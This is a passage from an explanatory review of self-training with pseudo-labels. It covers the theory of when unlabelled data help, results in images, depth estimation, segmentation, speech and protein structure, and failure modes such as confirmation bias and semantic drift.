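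The second term covers inputs near a class border, where even a perfect classifier is inconsistent. If c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, this term adds 2.4 × 0.5% = 1.2%, so a teacher with 10% error yields a student with at most 5.2% error. With c = 4 the bound is 8.0%, and with c = 3 it does not guarantee any improvement. Even with c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, the bound is below the teacher's own error only when that error is above 2%.

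Wei and colleagues also proved a result that needs no teacher. If every set of up to half a class expands, and the student must predict each class often enough, then consistency alone recovers the classes but not their names. With c = 1.5, the error is at most 3μ. On such data, a few human labels are needed only to name the groups already found from unlabelled data.

### What the theorem needs, and who can check it

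The theorem applies only if the teacher mislabels less than a third of each class. In addition, c can be no larger than one divided by the error rate in the worst class, so the 5.2% in the example holds only if the teacher mislabels at most a sixth of each class. If the teacher has the same 10% average error but mislabels a quarter of the birds, c is at most 4 and the bound rises to 8.0%.

A designer can estimate the error in each class from a labelled sample drawn from the same source as the unlabelled data, but such a sample usually does not exist after a distribution shift.

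Expansion is much harder to verify, because it is a property of all the images that could occur. It does not hold on a training set, whose images lie too far apart to be neighbours. The student has to generalise from the training images to the images between them. The basic theorem assumes unlimited data. For finite data, Wei and colleagues add error terms that shrink with the square root of the number of examples and grow with the size of the network's weights.

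They tested expansion on generated images so that they could search for neighbours outside a fixed dataset. A classifier trained on ten broad classes, such as dog, car and fruit, reached 93.74% accuracy, so it mislabelled 6.26% of images. They took 200 images from each class and searched near each one for an image that the classifier got wrong. They found one for 20% of them at a distance equivalent to changing each pixel by about 2.4% of its range. The mislabelled set therefore had a neighbourhood about 3.2 times its own size, slightly above the factor of 3 that the theorem needs. Self-training with a consistency term on 10,000 further images per class then raised accuracy to 95.69%. The closer a mislabelled image was to its correctly labelled neighbour, the more often the student corrected it.

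This evidence is encouraging but partial. The definition covers every small subset of a class, but the search measured the neighbourhood of only one set, the set of all the mistakes. The images were also synthetic.

Another experiment suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary. Wei and colleagues trained a model on plain handwritten digits and adapted it to digits on photographic backgrounds. The source model was right on 57.3% of the new images, so it mislabelled more than a third of at least one class. Training on pseudo-labels alone raised accuracy to 60.7%, and adding a consistency term raised it to 79.8%. The full method, which also let the student ignore some of the pseudo-labels that it fitted worst, reached 93.8%. It helped much less on photographs of house numbers, where it raised accuracy from 35.8% to 46.8%.

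*Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) analyses how much structure in unlabelled data can reduce the number of human labels needed. It treats the unlabelled inputs as points in a network and links those whose altered copies resemble each other. With n labelled examples, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n without the network, and in proportion to 1/n with it if few links join different classes. Four times as many labels therefore halve the first bound and cut the second to a quarter.

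### Limits in the worst case

All of these gains depend on an assumption about the classes. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked what unlabelled data can do without such an assumption. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of how the inputs are distributed, which no real system has, and worked out how many human labels it still needed.

The simplest case that Ben-David and colleagues study is a threshold on a line that separates two classes. A learner that doesn't use the distribution of the points needs at most 300 labels to have a 95% chance of an error below 1%. A learner that knows the distribution can place its threshold halfway, by probability, between the nearest labelled points of the two classes, and about 185 labels are enough. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reduce the number of labels needed by much more than a factor of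 two.

Stretching the line can turn any smooth distribution of inputs into an even one, and a threshold on the stretched line is still a threshold. Learning from clumped inputs is therefore exactly as hard as learning from evenly spread ones, and the clumps give no information about where the threshold lies. The paper finds that with noisy labels the saving is again at most a constant factor, for thresholds and for rules made of several intervals. It conjectures that the same holds for every kind of rule.

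Later work disputes the extent of this pessimism. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* presents a result against the common belief that the saving is marginal unless the classes fit the distribution of inputs. Singh et al. (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, describe large classes of problems where using unlabelled data clearly improves on supervised learning. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) examines whether unlabelled data can remove the need for extra labels in a newer theory of learning, and whether a learner would have to be far more complex to benefit.

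A worst-case result covers every possible labeling rule, including rules that cut through the middle of a dense group. Under the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues could show only that the saving in labels is at most a factor of about the number of dimensions. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10 contains 3,072 numbers, so the saving there could still be very large.

### Unlabelled data that mislead

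Ben-David and colleagues also showed that drawing the boundary through a sparse region can fail even when the data form two simple groups. Two bell curves centred at 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, overlap so much that the combined distribution has a single peak at 1, where the best boundary lies. A method that looks for sparse regions will push the boundary away from that point. In another example, one curve is wider than the other and the combined distribution has a dip, but a boundary placed there makes about a quarter more mistakes than the best one. With other single-peaked shapes, following the rule roughly doubles the number of mistakes. In all of these cases, a learner that ignored the unlabelled data would do better once it had enough labels.

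Cozman et al. (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, analysed the same danger in classifiers that model how each class generates its inputs. They showed that adding unlabelled data can raise the error where adding labelled data would lower it. They attributed this to bias, a systematic error that does not shrink with more data.

For example, suppose a filter assumes that messages fall into two groups, spam and wanted mail, but the messages differ most by language. With a hundred labelled messages, the filter learns a rough but useful boundary between spam and wanted mail. After a million unlabelled messages, the two groups that best describe the data are English and French. The filter then separates the languages, and further unlabelled data will only reinforce that split.

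### Whether the label causes the input

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed a way to predict which tasks can benefit from unlabelled inputs. They assume that the process turning a cause into an effect does not depend on how often each cause occurs. If the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs, P(x), then contains no information about the rule P(y|x), so unlabelled inputs don't help a model learn that rule. For example, force causes a metal part to bend, so a list of forces without the resulting bends does not help a model predict how far the part will bend under a given force.

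In many classification tasks, the label causes the input. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and in spam filtering, the sender's purpose shapes the message. The inputs are then a mixture of what each class produces, so groups among them tend to reflect the classes.

Schölkopf and colleagues reviewed results from three published studies and found that these fitted their prediction. They did not prove a theorem or run new experiments. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), researchers have since found a similar pattern in language tasks.

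Geiger and Kern (2025), in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*, supplied a proof for learners that hold explicit probabilities over what they do not know. Let θ describe the causes and ψ the mechanism that turns them into effects. If the learner's initial beliefs treat θ and ψ as unrelated, then

p(ψ | labelled and unlabelled data) = p(ψ | labelled data)

and the unlabelled causes drop out. If the initial beliefs connect the two, unlabelled causes do shift the learner's view of the mechanism, but the whole shift comes from the assumed connection. In one of their examples the learner starts with a correlation of 0.75 between θ and ψ, and both have an expected value of 0. After enough unlabelled causes to learn that θ is 1, the expected value of ψ moves to 0.75, although the learner has not seen a single effect. In their simulations, where no such connection existed, starting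 from a correlated belief slowed learning. The cluster assumption is a connection of the same sort, and it can mislead in the same way when the inputs cause the label.

In many tasks, some input features are causes of the label and others are effects of it. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) describes the two extremes, in which all the features are causes or all are effects. A diagnosis may draw on both smoking, a cause of the disease, and a cough, an effect of it. Any help from unlabelled patients would then have to come through the cough.

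Even when the inputs cause the label, unlabelled inputs can show where new cases lie. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that a model trained on limited data tends to fit a simple rule that is accurate only where its training inputs were common. If new inputs fall elsewhere, the rule can be wrong there even if the true relation between input and label hasn't changed.

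## What has self-training been used for, and how much has it helped?

Researchers have applied self-training to photographs, speech and protein structures. Later sections cover its use in malware detection, brain implants and language models that train on their own answers. The fairest way to measure its effect is to train the same model on the same human labels, with and without the pseudo-labels. Many published figures instead come from comparing a self-trained system with an older or rival one, so part of the gain may be due to a larger network or extra data.

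### Photographs

Self-training had mostly helped where labels were scarce, but Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) showed in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* that it could also improve a classifier with plenty of labels. ImageNet has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. For unlabelled images, their method, called Noisy Student, used JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million photographs, and ignored its labels.

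1. Train a teacher on the labelled photographs.
2. Sort the unlabelled collection with a small ImageNet classifier. Drop every image on which its confidence is 0.3 or less, keep at most the 130,000 most confident images in each class, and duplicate images in classes that have too few. This left 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.
3. Let the teacher assign soft labels to these images. The teacher sees clean, undistorted copies.
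4. Train a student at least as large as the teacher on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together. Distort the student's images and randomly switch off parts of its network during training.
5. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 3.

The final student was a network with 480 million weights. Trained on the ImageNet labels alone, it reached 85.5% accuracy. It reached 87.6% after one round of self-training, 88.1% after two and 88.4% after three. The last round also doubled the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in each batch, so the new teacher may not explain all of the final 0.3-point gain. The best earlier result was 86.4%, from a model that had used 3.5 billion tagged Instagram images.

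The gain was much larger on unusual images. The same network's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, and from 66.6% to 77.8% on images with artificial blur, fog and similar damage. Xie and colleagues had not designed the method for such images and called the improvement surprising.

These results needed a very large student, and training the largest network took six days on 2,048 processor cores. A single round with a teacher and student of the same size raised accuracy by about 0.8 points at all eight sizes tested.

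In the same study, a mid-sized network reached 84.0% accuracy with labels alone and 85.1% with noisy self-training on 130 million images, but only 84.3% without noise on the unlabelled images. With 1.3 million unlabelled images, the noise-free student scored 83.2%, slightly below the 83.3% from labels alone in that experiment. This agrees with the earlier result that training on unaltered soft labels does not push a student's predictions away from its teacher's.

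### Depth

Depth estimation means predicting how far away each point in a photograph is. People cannot label these distances by eye, and the sensors that measure them are expensive and leave gaps. In this task, a pseudo-label is a complete map of predicted depths.

*Depth Anything* (2024) trained a depth-estimation teacher on 1.5 million labelled images, then used it to label 62 million others from eight public collections. Plain self-training barely helped. Averaged over six test sets, the error relative to the true depth was 18.0% for a model trained on labelled images alone and 17.9% after adding the pseudo-labelled ones. The researchers suspected that the teacher and student made the same mistakes on the new images because they shared a design and pretraining.

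They then made the student's task harder by distorting colours, blurring images and, half the time, pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another. The teacher still labelled clean images. The harder task reduced the average error to 17.3%. Adding a loss that kept the student's internal features close to those of a general-purpose image network reduced it to 16.7%.

The next version, *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024), dropped the labelled photographs. The team had found that sensors misread glass and that other measuring methods fail on plain surfaces and moving objects. Models trained on such labels make the same errors. Computer-generated scenes have exact depths, but they look too clean and cover few kinds of place. The team therefore trained a very large teacher on 595,000 computer-generated images, used it to label 62 million real photographs, and trained smaller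 students on those photographs. In each photograph, training ignored the 10% of the area where the student's loss was highest, because the labels there were the most likely to be wrong.

The researchers tested the students on 1,000 varied photographs with pairs of points marked on them. People decided which point in each pair was nearer, and two other annotators checked each answer. The table shows the share of pairs each student got right.

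| Student | Computer-generated images only | Both kinds of image | Pseudo-labelled photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.8% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Medium | 92.9% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Large | 96.0% | 97.3% | 97.1% |

The smallest student gained most, cutting its errors by more than half, but no student passed the teacher, which scored 97.4%. The students' labels came from a much larger network, so much of the benefit is distillation. The students also improved on test sets made by other groups. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the share of points whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth rose from 88.9% to 93.6% for the small student and from 93.7% to 94.6% for the large one.

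Yang and colleagues also trained one model on the depth labels supplied with a public dataset and another on their teacher's pseudo-labels for the same photographs. The first got 80.2% of the point pairs right and the second 89.7%.

Other developers now use Depth Anything V2 to fill in missing measurements. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Slow* (2026) studies depth estimation for very low-power chips. On average, 7.8% of the points in its training images had no valid sensor reading, so it replaced the training labels with the model's predictions, rescaled to match the sensor's range. It kept the original readings for testing.

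The third version, *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reconstructs a scene from any number of photographs. Its teacher again learned only from computer-generated images. Where real measurements exist, the method uses them to correct the teacher's output. For each image, it finds the scale s and shift t that make s × (predicted depth) + t best fit the measured points, ignoring outliers. The resulting label keeps the teacher's fine detail and takes its overall distances from the measurements.

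The measured effect was mixed. Lin and colleagues trained the same network with and without the teacher's labels and scored its reconstructions on a scale from 0 to 100. The labels raised the score from 16.0 to 47.0 on a set of computer-generated rooms full of fine detail, from 47.7 to 51.1 on one set of real rooms and from 40.3 to 47.6 on another. They lowered it from 57.6 to 55.4 on a mixed set of indoor and outdoor scenes. In a separate test of distances on KITTI, the average error was 8.6% with the labels and 6.7% without, although the labels gave the depth maps visibly sharper edges. The teacher's labels seem to help most with detail, and they can reduce accuracy somewhat where good measurements already exist. Sensor-based test sets may also understate the benefit, since they contain sensor errors.

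### Outlining objects

Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to an object. Drawing these outlines, called masks, by hand is slow. Meta's first Segment Anything Model, from 2023, learned from masks that annotators had drawn with the help of earlier versions of the model. The model then produced masks unaided, and these made up more than 99% of the finished dataset of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million photographs. As a check, annotators corrected about 50,000 of the automatic masks by hand, and 94% of the originals overlapped their corrected versions by more than 90%.

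The latest major version, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), finds every object that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". To build its training data, an AI model proposes phrases for an image, and another model draws the masks. Annotators accept or reject each mask, then check whether the masks cover every matching object in the image. If they don't, people add, remove or redraw masks.

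In the first phase, people did all the checking and produced 4.3 million pairs of an image and a phrase. Carion and colleagues then used those decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a language model that can also read images, to make the same two checks. These automatic verifiers roughly doubled the speed of labelling and let people concentrate on the hard cases. This second phase added 122 million pairs. The researchers retrained SAM 3 on the growing collection six times during it and seven times in the next phase. The resulting high-quality set has 52 million masks. The mature system also labelled a separate set of 1.4 billion masks with no human involvement.

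On a standard test with many rare kinds of object, SAM 3 scored 48.8 for mask accuracy, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system. Neither system had trained on that test's labels. SAM 3 also has a new design and much more varied training data, so the gap doesn't show how much the machine-made masks helped.

### Speech

Speech recognition has plenty of unlabelled data because recordings are easy to find but transcripts are expensive. Researchers measure errors with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

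Much of the early work used LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of audiobook readings. Kahn, Lee and Hannun (2020), in *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, trained a model on 100 transcribed hours and had it transcribe the rest. Such recognisers sometimes repeat a phrase or stop before the end of a sentence, so the researchers removed transcripts that showed signs of either fault or that the model was least sure about. They also used four models to label the data, which gave the student model more varied transcripts. On noisier recordings, the word error rate was 33.9% lower, in relative terms, than for a model trained on the 100 hours alone. On clean recordings, self-training closed 59.3% of the gap to a model trained with correct transcripts for everything.

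By then, speech models could also learn from raw audio through self-supervised pretraining. *Self-training and Pre-training are Complementary for Speech Recognition* (Xu, Baevski and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pseudo-labels still helped such a model. With 53,000 hours of raw audio and ten minutes of transcribed speech, pretraining alone had given word error rates of 4.8% on clean recordings and 8.2% on harder ones. Adding self-training reduced them to 3.0% and 5.2%. A separate language model, trained on text, helped choose the transcripts used as labels, so the labels contained knowledge of English that ten minutes of speech could not supply.

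Commercial developers soon used self-training on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, on one million hours of audio with transcripts of uneven quality and four million hours transcribed by the previous version, large-v2. OpenAI reported that large-v3 made 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 across many languages. Large-v3 was trained on far more audio of both kinds, so the comparison does not show how much large-v2's transcripts helped.

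Whisper large-v3 has itself been used as a teacher. *Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025), a project led by NVIDIA, used it to transcribe about 1.06 million hours of speech in 25 European languages and kept 643,000 hours (61%) after filtering.

1. Find the parts of a recording that contain speech, because Whisper tends to invent text during silence and noise.
2. Identify the language, then transcribe the recording in that language. Discard recordings whose language does not match their description. In one source, only about 20% of the recordings listed as Bulgarian or Ukrainian survived.
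3. Discard transcripts with repeated phrases, implausibly long words or phrases that Whisper often invents. "Thank you very much" is on the list, as is a French television subtitle credit.
4. Discard transcripts with far too many or too few characters for the length of the recording.
5. Ask a language model to restore punctuation and capital letters. If its version differs from Whisper's by more than 5% of characters, keep Whisper's.

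Koluguri and colleagues tested the filtering by training the same network once on their transcripts and once on those of MOSEL, an earlier collection that Whisper had also transcribed. With 14,000 hours of their English data, the network had an average word error rate of 12.57% on a public set of benchmarks, compared with 12.68% with 23,500 hours from MOSEL. In Croatian, it did slightly better with 2,100 hours of their data than with 2,700 hours from MOSEL. Stricter filtering therefore made up for having less data. Both collections use Whisper's labels, so the experiment does not measure how well a model would do without pseudo-labels.

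Researchers now use Granary as ordinary training data. *Which Data Matter?* (2026), a study of how to choose training recordings for a particular use, takes most of its training speech from Granary's English part and argues that the collection's size and variety help to offset errors in the labels. That argument is reasonable for random errors, but not for errors that Whisper makes consistently on a particular name or accent.

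### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Determining one shape in the laboratory can take months, and databases hold hundreds of millions of amino acid sequences whose shapes nobody has measured. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, first trained a network on experimentally determined structures. They used it to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network of the same design from scratch, a step they called self-distillation, with about three quarters of the examples drawn from the predictions and one quarter from experiments. They gave the new network only part of each protein and a reduced sample of the related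 sequences it uses as clues, which made the first network's predictions harder to reproduce, much as distorting a photograph makes its label harder to reproduce. In ablation tests, which add or remove one part of a system at a time, the network trained with the extra predictions was more accurate than the one trained on experimental structures alone.

AlphaFold 3 was trained on predicted structures for a different purpose, to correct an error in its early versions. The model generates a structure step by step from random noise, and those versions wrongly predicted compact shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) added structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. They reported that this greatly reduced the error. AlphaFold-Multimer,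 the teacher, predicts shapeless stretches as long, loose ribbons, and AlphaFold 3 did much the same after training on its output.

### Comparisons with well-tuned baselines

Teams promoting a method reported most of the gains above. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods with a baseline that used only labeled data, giving each the same network and the same amount of tuning.

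A network trained only on 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 had an error of 20.3%. Pseudo-labelling reduced this to 17.8%, and the best semi-supervised method to 13.1%. These gains are smaller than many papers had claimed, because those papers had tuned their baselines less. A network trained first to classify ImageNet photographs, and then on the 4,000 labelled images alone, had an error of 12.1%, lower than any of the semi-supervised methods. In the same experiments, adding unlabelled images from classes absent from the labelled set could make a model worse than using no unlabelled images at all.

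Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a harder task and more labels. The task was to find and name objects in photographs from COCO, a widely used collection. They compared pretraining, in which a network learned to classify ImageNet photographs before it trained on COCO, with self-training, in which a teacher trained on COCO pseudo-labelled the ImageNet photographs. Pretraining helped when only a fifth of the COCO labels were available and hurt when all of them were. Self-training helped at every amount of labelled data, by 1.3 to 3.4 points of average precision, a score out of 100.

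The two studies differ in how useful ImageNet was for the task. ImageNet's classes are close to those of CIFAR-10, so a network pretrained on them has already learned most of what it needs. Pretraining on ImageNet classes helps much less with locating objects, whereas a COCO teacher's pseudo-labels train the network directly on that task.

### When a large pretrained model is available

Since then, image networks pretrained on very large collections have become the usual starting point. Two common ones are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without labels. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlabelled data still help these networks. CLIP and DINOv2 already do well on CIFAR-10 with almost no further training, so they used six harder tasks, including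 textures, satellite photographs and eye scans. They ran each task with two amounts of labelled data, which ranged from 1 to 80 images per class across the six tasks.

They also avoided tuning on a large labelled set, because that would have given the methods hidden help, as Lee's 1,000 tuning labels did. For each choice of settings, they computed seven measures on unlabelled images, such as how cleanly the model's features formed groups, and picked the settings with the best average rank across the measures.

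When training adjusted all of a network's weights, using only a few labelled images worked as well as the semi-supervised methods or better. Results improved when training changed only a small part of the network, as LoRA and AdaptFormer do by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. The table gives the average accuracy over the twelve settings.

| Network and training method | Labels only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | Plain self-training | Pooled pseudo-labels |
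|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 59.7% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 53.7% | 56.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 61.5% |

FixMatch, which gave large gains on small networks with no pretraining, scored below the labels-only model in every row. SoftMatch helped CLIP but hurt DINOv2. Plain self-training, in which one model labels everything once and a fresh copy trains on the labels, changed the average by between −3.1 and +1.1 points. When SoftMatch started from a model already trained on the labelled images, it lowered that model's accuracy on all three tasks where the researchers tried this.

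The last column shows the method that Zhang, Mai and colleagues propose. They trained four teachers, one for each row of the table, and gave each teacher one vote per image. If three teachers chose "moderate" and one chose "severe", the soft label was 0.75 moderate and 0.25 severe. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained network on these labels in a single round of self-training, with no confidence threshold. Voting worked better than averaging the teachers' probabilities, because averaging lets the most confident teachers dominate.

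Pooling raised the average by 4.8 to 9.9 points over labels alone. Some of that gain came from combining two pretrained networks with different strengths. When both teachers used the same pretrained network, the gain was 0.7 to 6.4 points.

In the eye-scan task, a model grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from photographs of the eye. The training set has about 36,800 images. With 80 labelled images per grade (400 in total), plain self-training raised accuracy in all four set-ups, but by only 0.6 to 2.9 points. The best result rose from 53.1% to 56.0%. Pooling helped the weaker models much more, taking CLIP with LoRA from 42.2% to 51.1%, but it lowered the strongest one slightly, to 52.5%. FixMatch was worse than labels alone in three of the four set-ups. All of these accuracies are far too low for clinical use, and 400 expert labels may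 be too few for this task.

The effect of self-training varies widely between tasks. On satellite photographs with two labels per class, SoftMatch raised the accuracy of CLIP with LoRA from 72.1% to 83.7%. On KITTI, which involves sorting street scenes into four classes by distance to a vehicle, it lowered the accuracy of DINOv2 with LoRA from 71.7% to 27.9%, close to guessing. *Erasing the Bias* (2024) suggests one possible cause of poor results. Pretrained networks favour some groups of classes because their original training data contained more of them, and a biased model will produce biased pseudo-labels. In tests by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, the method proposed in that paper, FineSSL, did very well on the satellite photographs but on average did worse than training on the labels alone.

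### What the successful cases have in common

The large gains came from starting with a model that was already good at the task. Xie and colleagues found that better teachers made better students, and that methods in which a network labels images while it is still being trained did less well on ImageNet because its early labels are poor. Yang and colleagues trained four families of pretrained network on computer-generated images to serve as teachers for depth estimation. Only the largest DINOv2 model gave adequate results on real photographs, and even it made errors on skies and human heads, which its training scenes rarely contained.

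The unlabelled data also resembled the test data. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added only pseudo-labelled photographs of interiors. The share of points with accurate depth rose from 92.8% to 97.0% on an indoor test set and from 88.9% to 91.3% on street scenes, so dissimilar data can help too, but by less. Noisy Student used a low confidence threshold to filter out dissimilar photographs, since many in JFT show nothing that ImageNet has a class for.

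Most of the projects used some information that the teacher did not have. SAM 3 used human reviewers, Depth Anything 3 used distance measurements, and the LibriSpeech systems used a language model trained on text. AlphaFold 2 continued to train on experimental structures alongside its own predictions. Noisy Student used the least outside information, but its student still trained on the human-labelled photographs throughout, and Xie and colleagues found this worked better than training on pseudo-labels first and human labels afterwards.

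These checks can weaken when the data change. When Carion and colleagues moved to new kinds of image, the automatic verifier that judged mask quality still worked without new human labels. But the one that checked for missing objects became reliable only after people labeled some examples from each new kind of image.

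## How does self-training go wrong even when the data stay the same?

Self-training can make a classifier worse even when all new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, if the classifier starts out weak or gets no correction from outside the loop.

### Confirmation bias

The usual cause is confirmation bias, in which a model becomes surer of its own mistakes by training on them. In the earlier spam example, the filter mislabelled a school's raffle newsletters because they contained the word "prize". Suppose it gives one of them a spam probability of 0.96, which passes the 0.95 threshold, and training on that label raises the probability to 0.99. The school's other newsletters use similar words, so their spam probabilities rise too, and one goes from 0.90 to 0.96. In the next round the filter trains on that newsletter as spam as well, which raises the others further. Raising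 the threshold would then do little good, because the wrong labels are now among the most confident.

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network on the labelled images for ten passes, then used it to give every unlabelled image a soft label, with no confidence threshold. After each further pass, they replaced those labels with the network's latest predictions. The table shows the error on held-out images for this method and for two changes to it.

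| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 human-labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both changes | 13.68% | 6.90% |

The same network trained on the human labels alone had an error of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have hurt with 500 labels, though it helped a good deal with 4,000. The comparison is rough because the labels-only network used stronger regularisation and was tested on a different set of images.

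Arazo and colleagues checked whether the network was becoming more confident in its wrong predictions. For the images it misclassified, they averaged the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the classes and the network's prediction. With ten classes, this value is 2.30 when the prediction is uniform and 4.15 when the network assigns a probability of 0.91 to one wrong class and 0.01 to each of the others. The average rose steeply during plain pseudo-labelling, and both changes kept it lower.

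Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same random proportion, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% ship gets the label (0.7 cat, 0.3 ship). The network therefore rarely trains towards complete certainty, and a wrong label on one image is diluted by the label of another. The minimum of 16 human-labelled images per batch ensures that the network regularly sees correct labels. Without it, with 500 labels and batches of 100 images, a batch would contain about one human-labelled image on average, and the pseudo-labels would almost entirely decide what the network learns. Repeating the human-labelled images too often also reduces accuracy. With 64 per batch, the error with 500 labels rose to 19.40%.

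How well the fix works depends on the network design. With both changes and 500 labels, a different common design had an error of 29.50%. The error fell to 10.94% only after the researchers also added random colour changes and switched off parts of the network during training.

Later methods have reduced the error further when labels are fairly plentiful. For 4,000 labels, Kage and colleagues list an error of 3.1% for a 2025 method, compared with the 6.0% that Arazo and colleagues reached with their full recipe. Learning from few labels remains harder. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that confirmation bias is more severe with fewer labels, and that extra pseudo-labels obtained by clustering help most when they are added early, before the model has trained on many of its own errors. Another remedy, which *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) lists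 alongside mixup and adaptive thresholds, is to restart the model from fresh weights each round, so that the student learns from its teacher's labels without inheriting the teacher's confidence.

### Semantic drift

Researchers who extract word lists from text met the same problem earlier and called it semantic drift. Their programs start with a few seed terms for a category, find phrases that often surround those terms, use the phrases to find new terms, and repeat. Murphy and Curran write in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* that the meaning of the extracted terms quickly drifts away from the seeds. For example, a list of women's first names can turn into a list of flowers once it includes Iris and Rose, because the phrases around those two words also surround "tulip".

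In *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, McIntosh and Curran (2009) built lists of terms for ten biomedical categories, such as diseases, drugs and cell types, from about 16 million abstracts of medical papers. Each list began with five seed terms and gained five more in each of 200 rounds. Two experts then judged the terms. In the better of the two programs tested, the share of correct terms fell from 90.3% among the first 200 to 82.3% among terms 401 to 600 and 62.0% among terms 801 to 1,000. The share among the first 100 also varied with the choice of seeds, from 79.3% to 93.5% across ten random sets of correct seeds.

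McIntosh and Curran's remedy compares each candidate term with the start of the list and with its end:

drift = (average similarity to the earliest terms) / (average similarity to the latest terms)

Suppose "tulip" has an average similarity of 0.02 to the first hundred names and 0.20 to the last five entries. The ratio is 0.1, which is below the filter's cut-off of 0.2, so the filter rejects the word. The filter raised precision by about ten points in the later rounds.

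It also helps to grow competing lists at the same time, so that once "tulip" is on the list of flowers, it can't be added to the list of names. McIntosh (2010), in *Unsupervised discovery of negative categories in lexicon bootstrapping*, started from a program that already had the drift filter. Of the first 1,000 terms it added, 68.6% were correct. Adding four competing categories chosen by an expert raised this to 82.8%, while a second expert's categories raised it to only 77.8%. Finding good categories took one biomedical expert about 15 days, so McIntosh had the program build them from clusters of rejected terms, and the results came close to those with the experts' categories.

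### How much harm repeated rounds can do

Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on the damage self-training can do when the distribution never changes. The result covers two-class linear classifiers with capped weights, trained on hard labels and unlimited unlabelled data. It uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for an input on the wrong side of the boundary, 0 for an input on the right side by at least a full margin, and between 0 and 1 for an input on the right side but closer to the boundary. The average ramp loss is therefore never lower than the error rate.

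A single round of self-training can nearly double the loss. Suppose a filter gives each message one score and the margin is 1. Half of all messages are wanted mail and score −10. The rest are spam: 5% of all messages score 0, 4.9% score 1 and 40.1% score 10. The filter's boundary lies just above 0, so it labels the spam at 0 as wanted mail, and its loss is about 5%. The student, trained on the filter's labels, has to separate "wanted mail" at 0 from spam at 1, and the two groups are too close together for both to have a full margin. Its loss on these pseudo-labels would be about 5% if it left the boundary near 0 and 4.9% if it moved the boundary to 1, so it moves the boundary. Against the true labels, both groups of spam now count as full losses, and the student's loss is 9.9%.

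But the loss cannot keep doubling. The proof tracks a second quantity, the loss the model would have if all its predictions were right. This is roughly the number of inputs close to the boundary.

1. At the start, this quantity is no larger than the true loss, α₀.
2. A round of self-training can lower it or leave it alone, but never raise it.
3. A round can add no more than this quantity to the true loss.

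Each round therefore adds at most α₀ to the loss, so after T rounds the loss is at most (T + 1)α₀. A model that starts with a loss of 5% can reach at most 10% after one round and 25% after four, whereas doubling every round would take it to 80% after four. When the distribution shifts, the second step fails and the loss can grow exponentially, as the next section explains.

This is a worst case, so it does not show how often self-training does harm on ordinary data. It also does not apply to deep networks like the one Arazo and colleagues tested. It is useful because it shows how much the outcome depends on the starting model. A model that begins with a loss of 1% cannot exceed 5% after the same four rounds.

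### Rare classes

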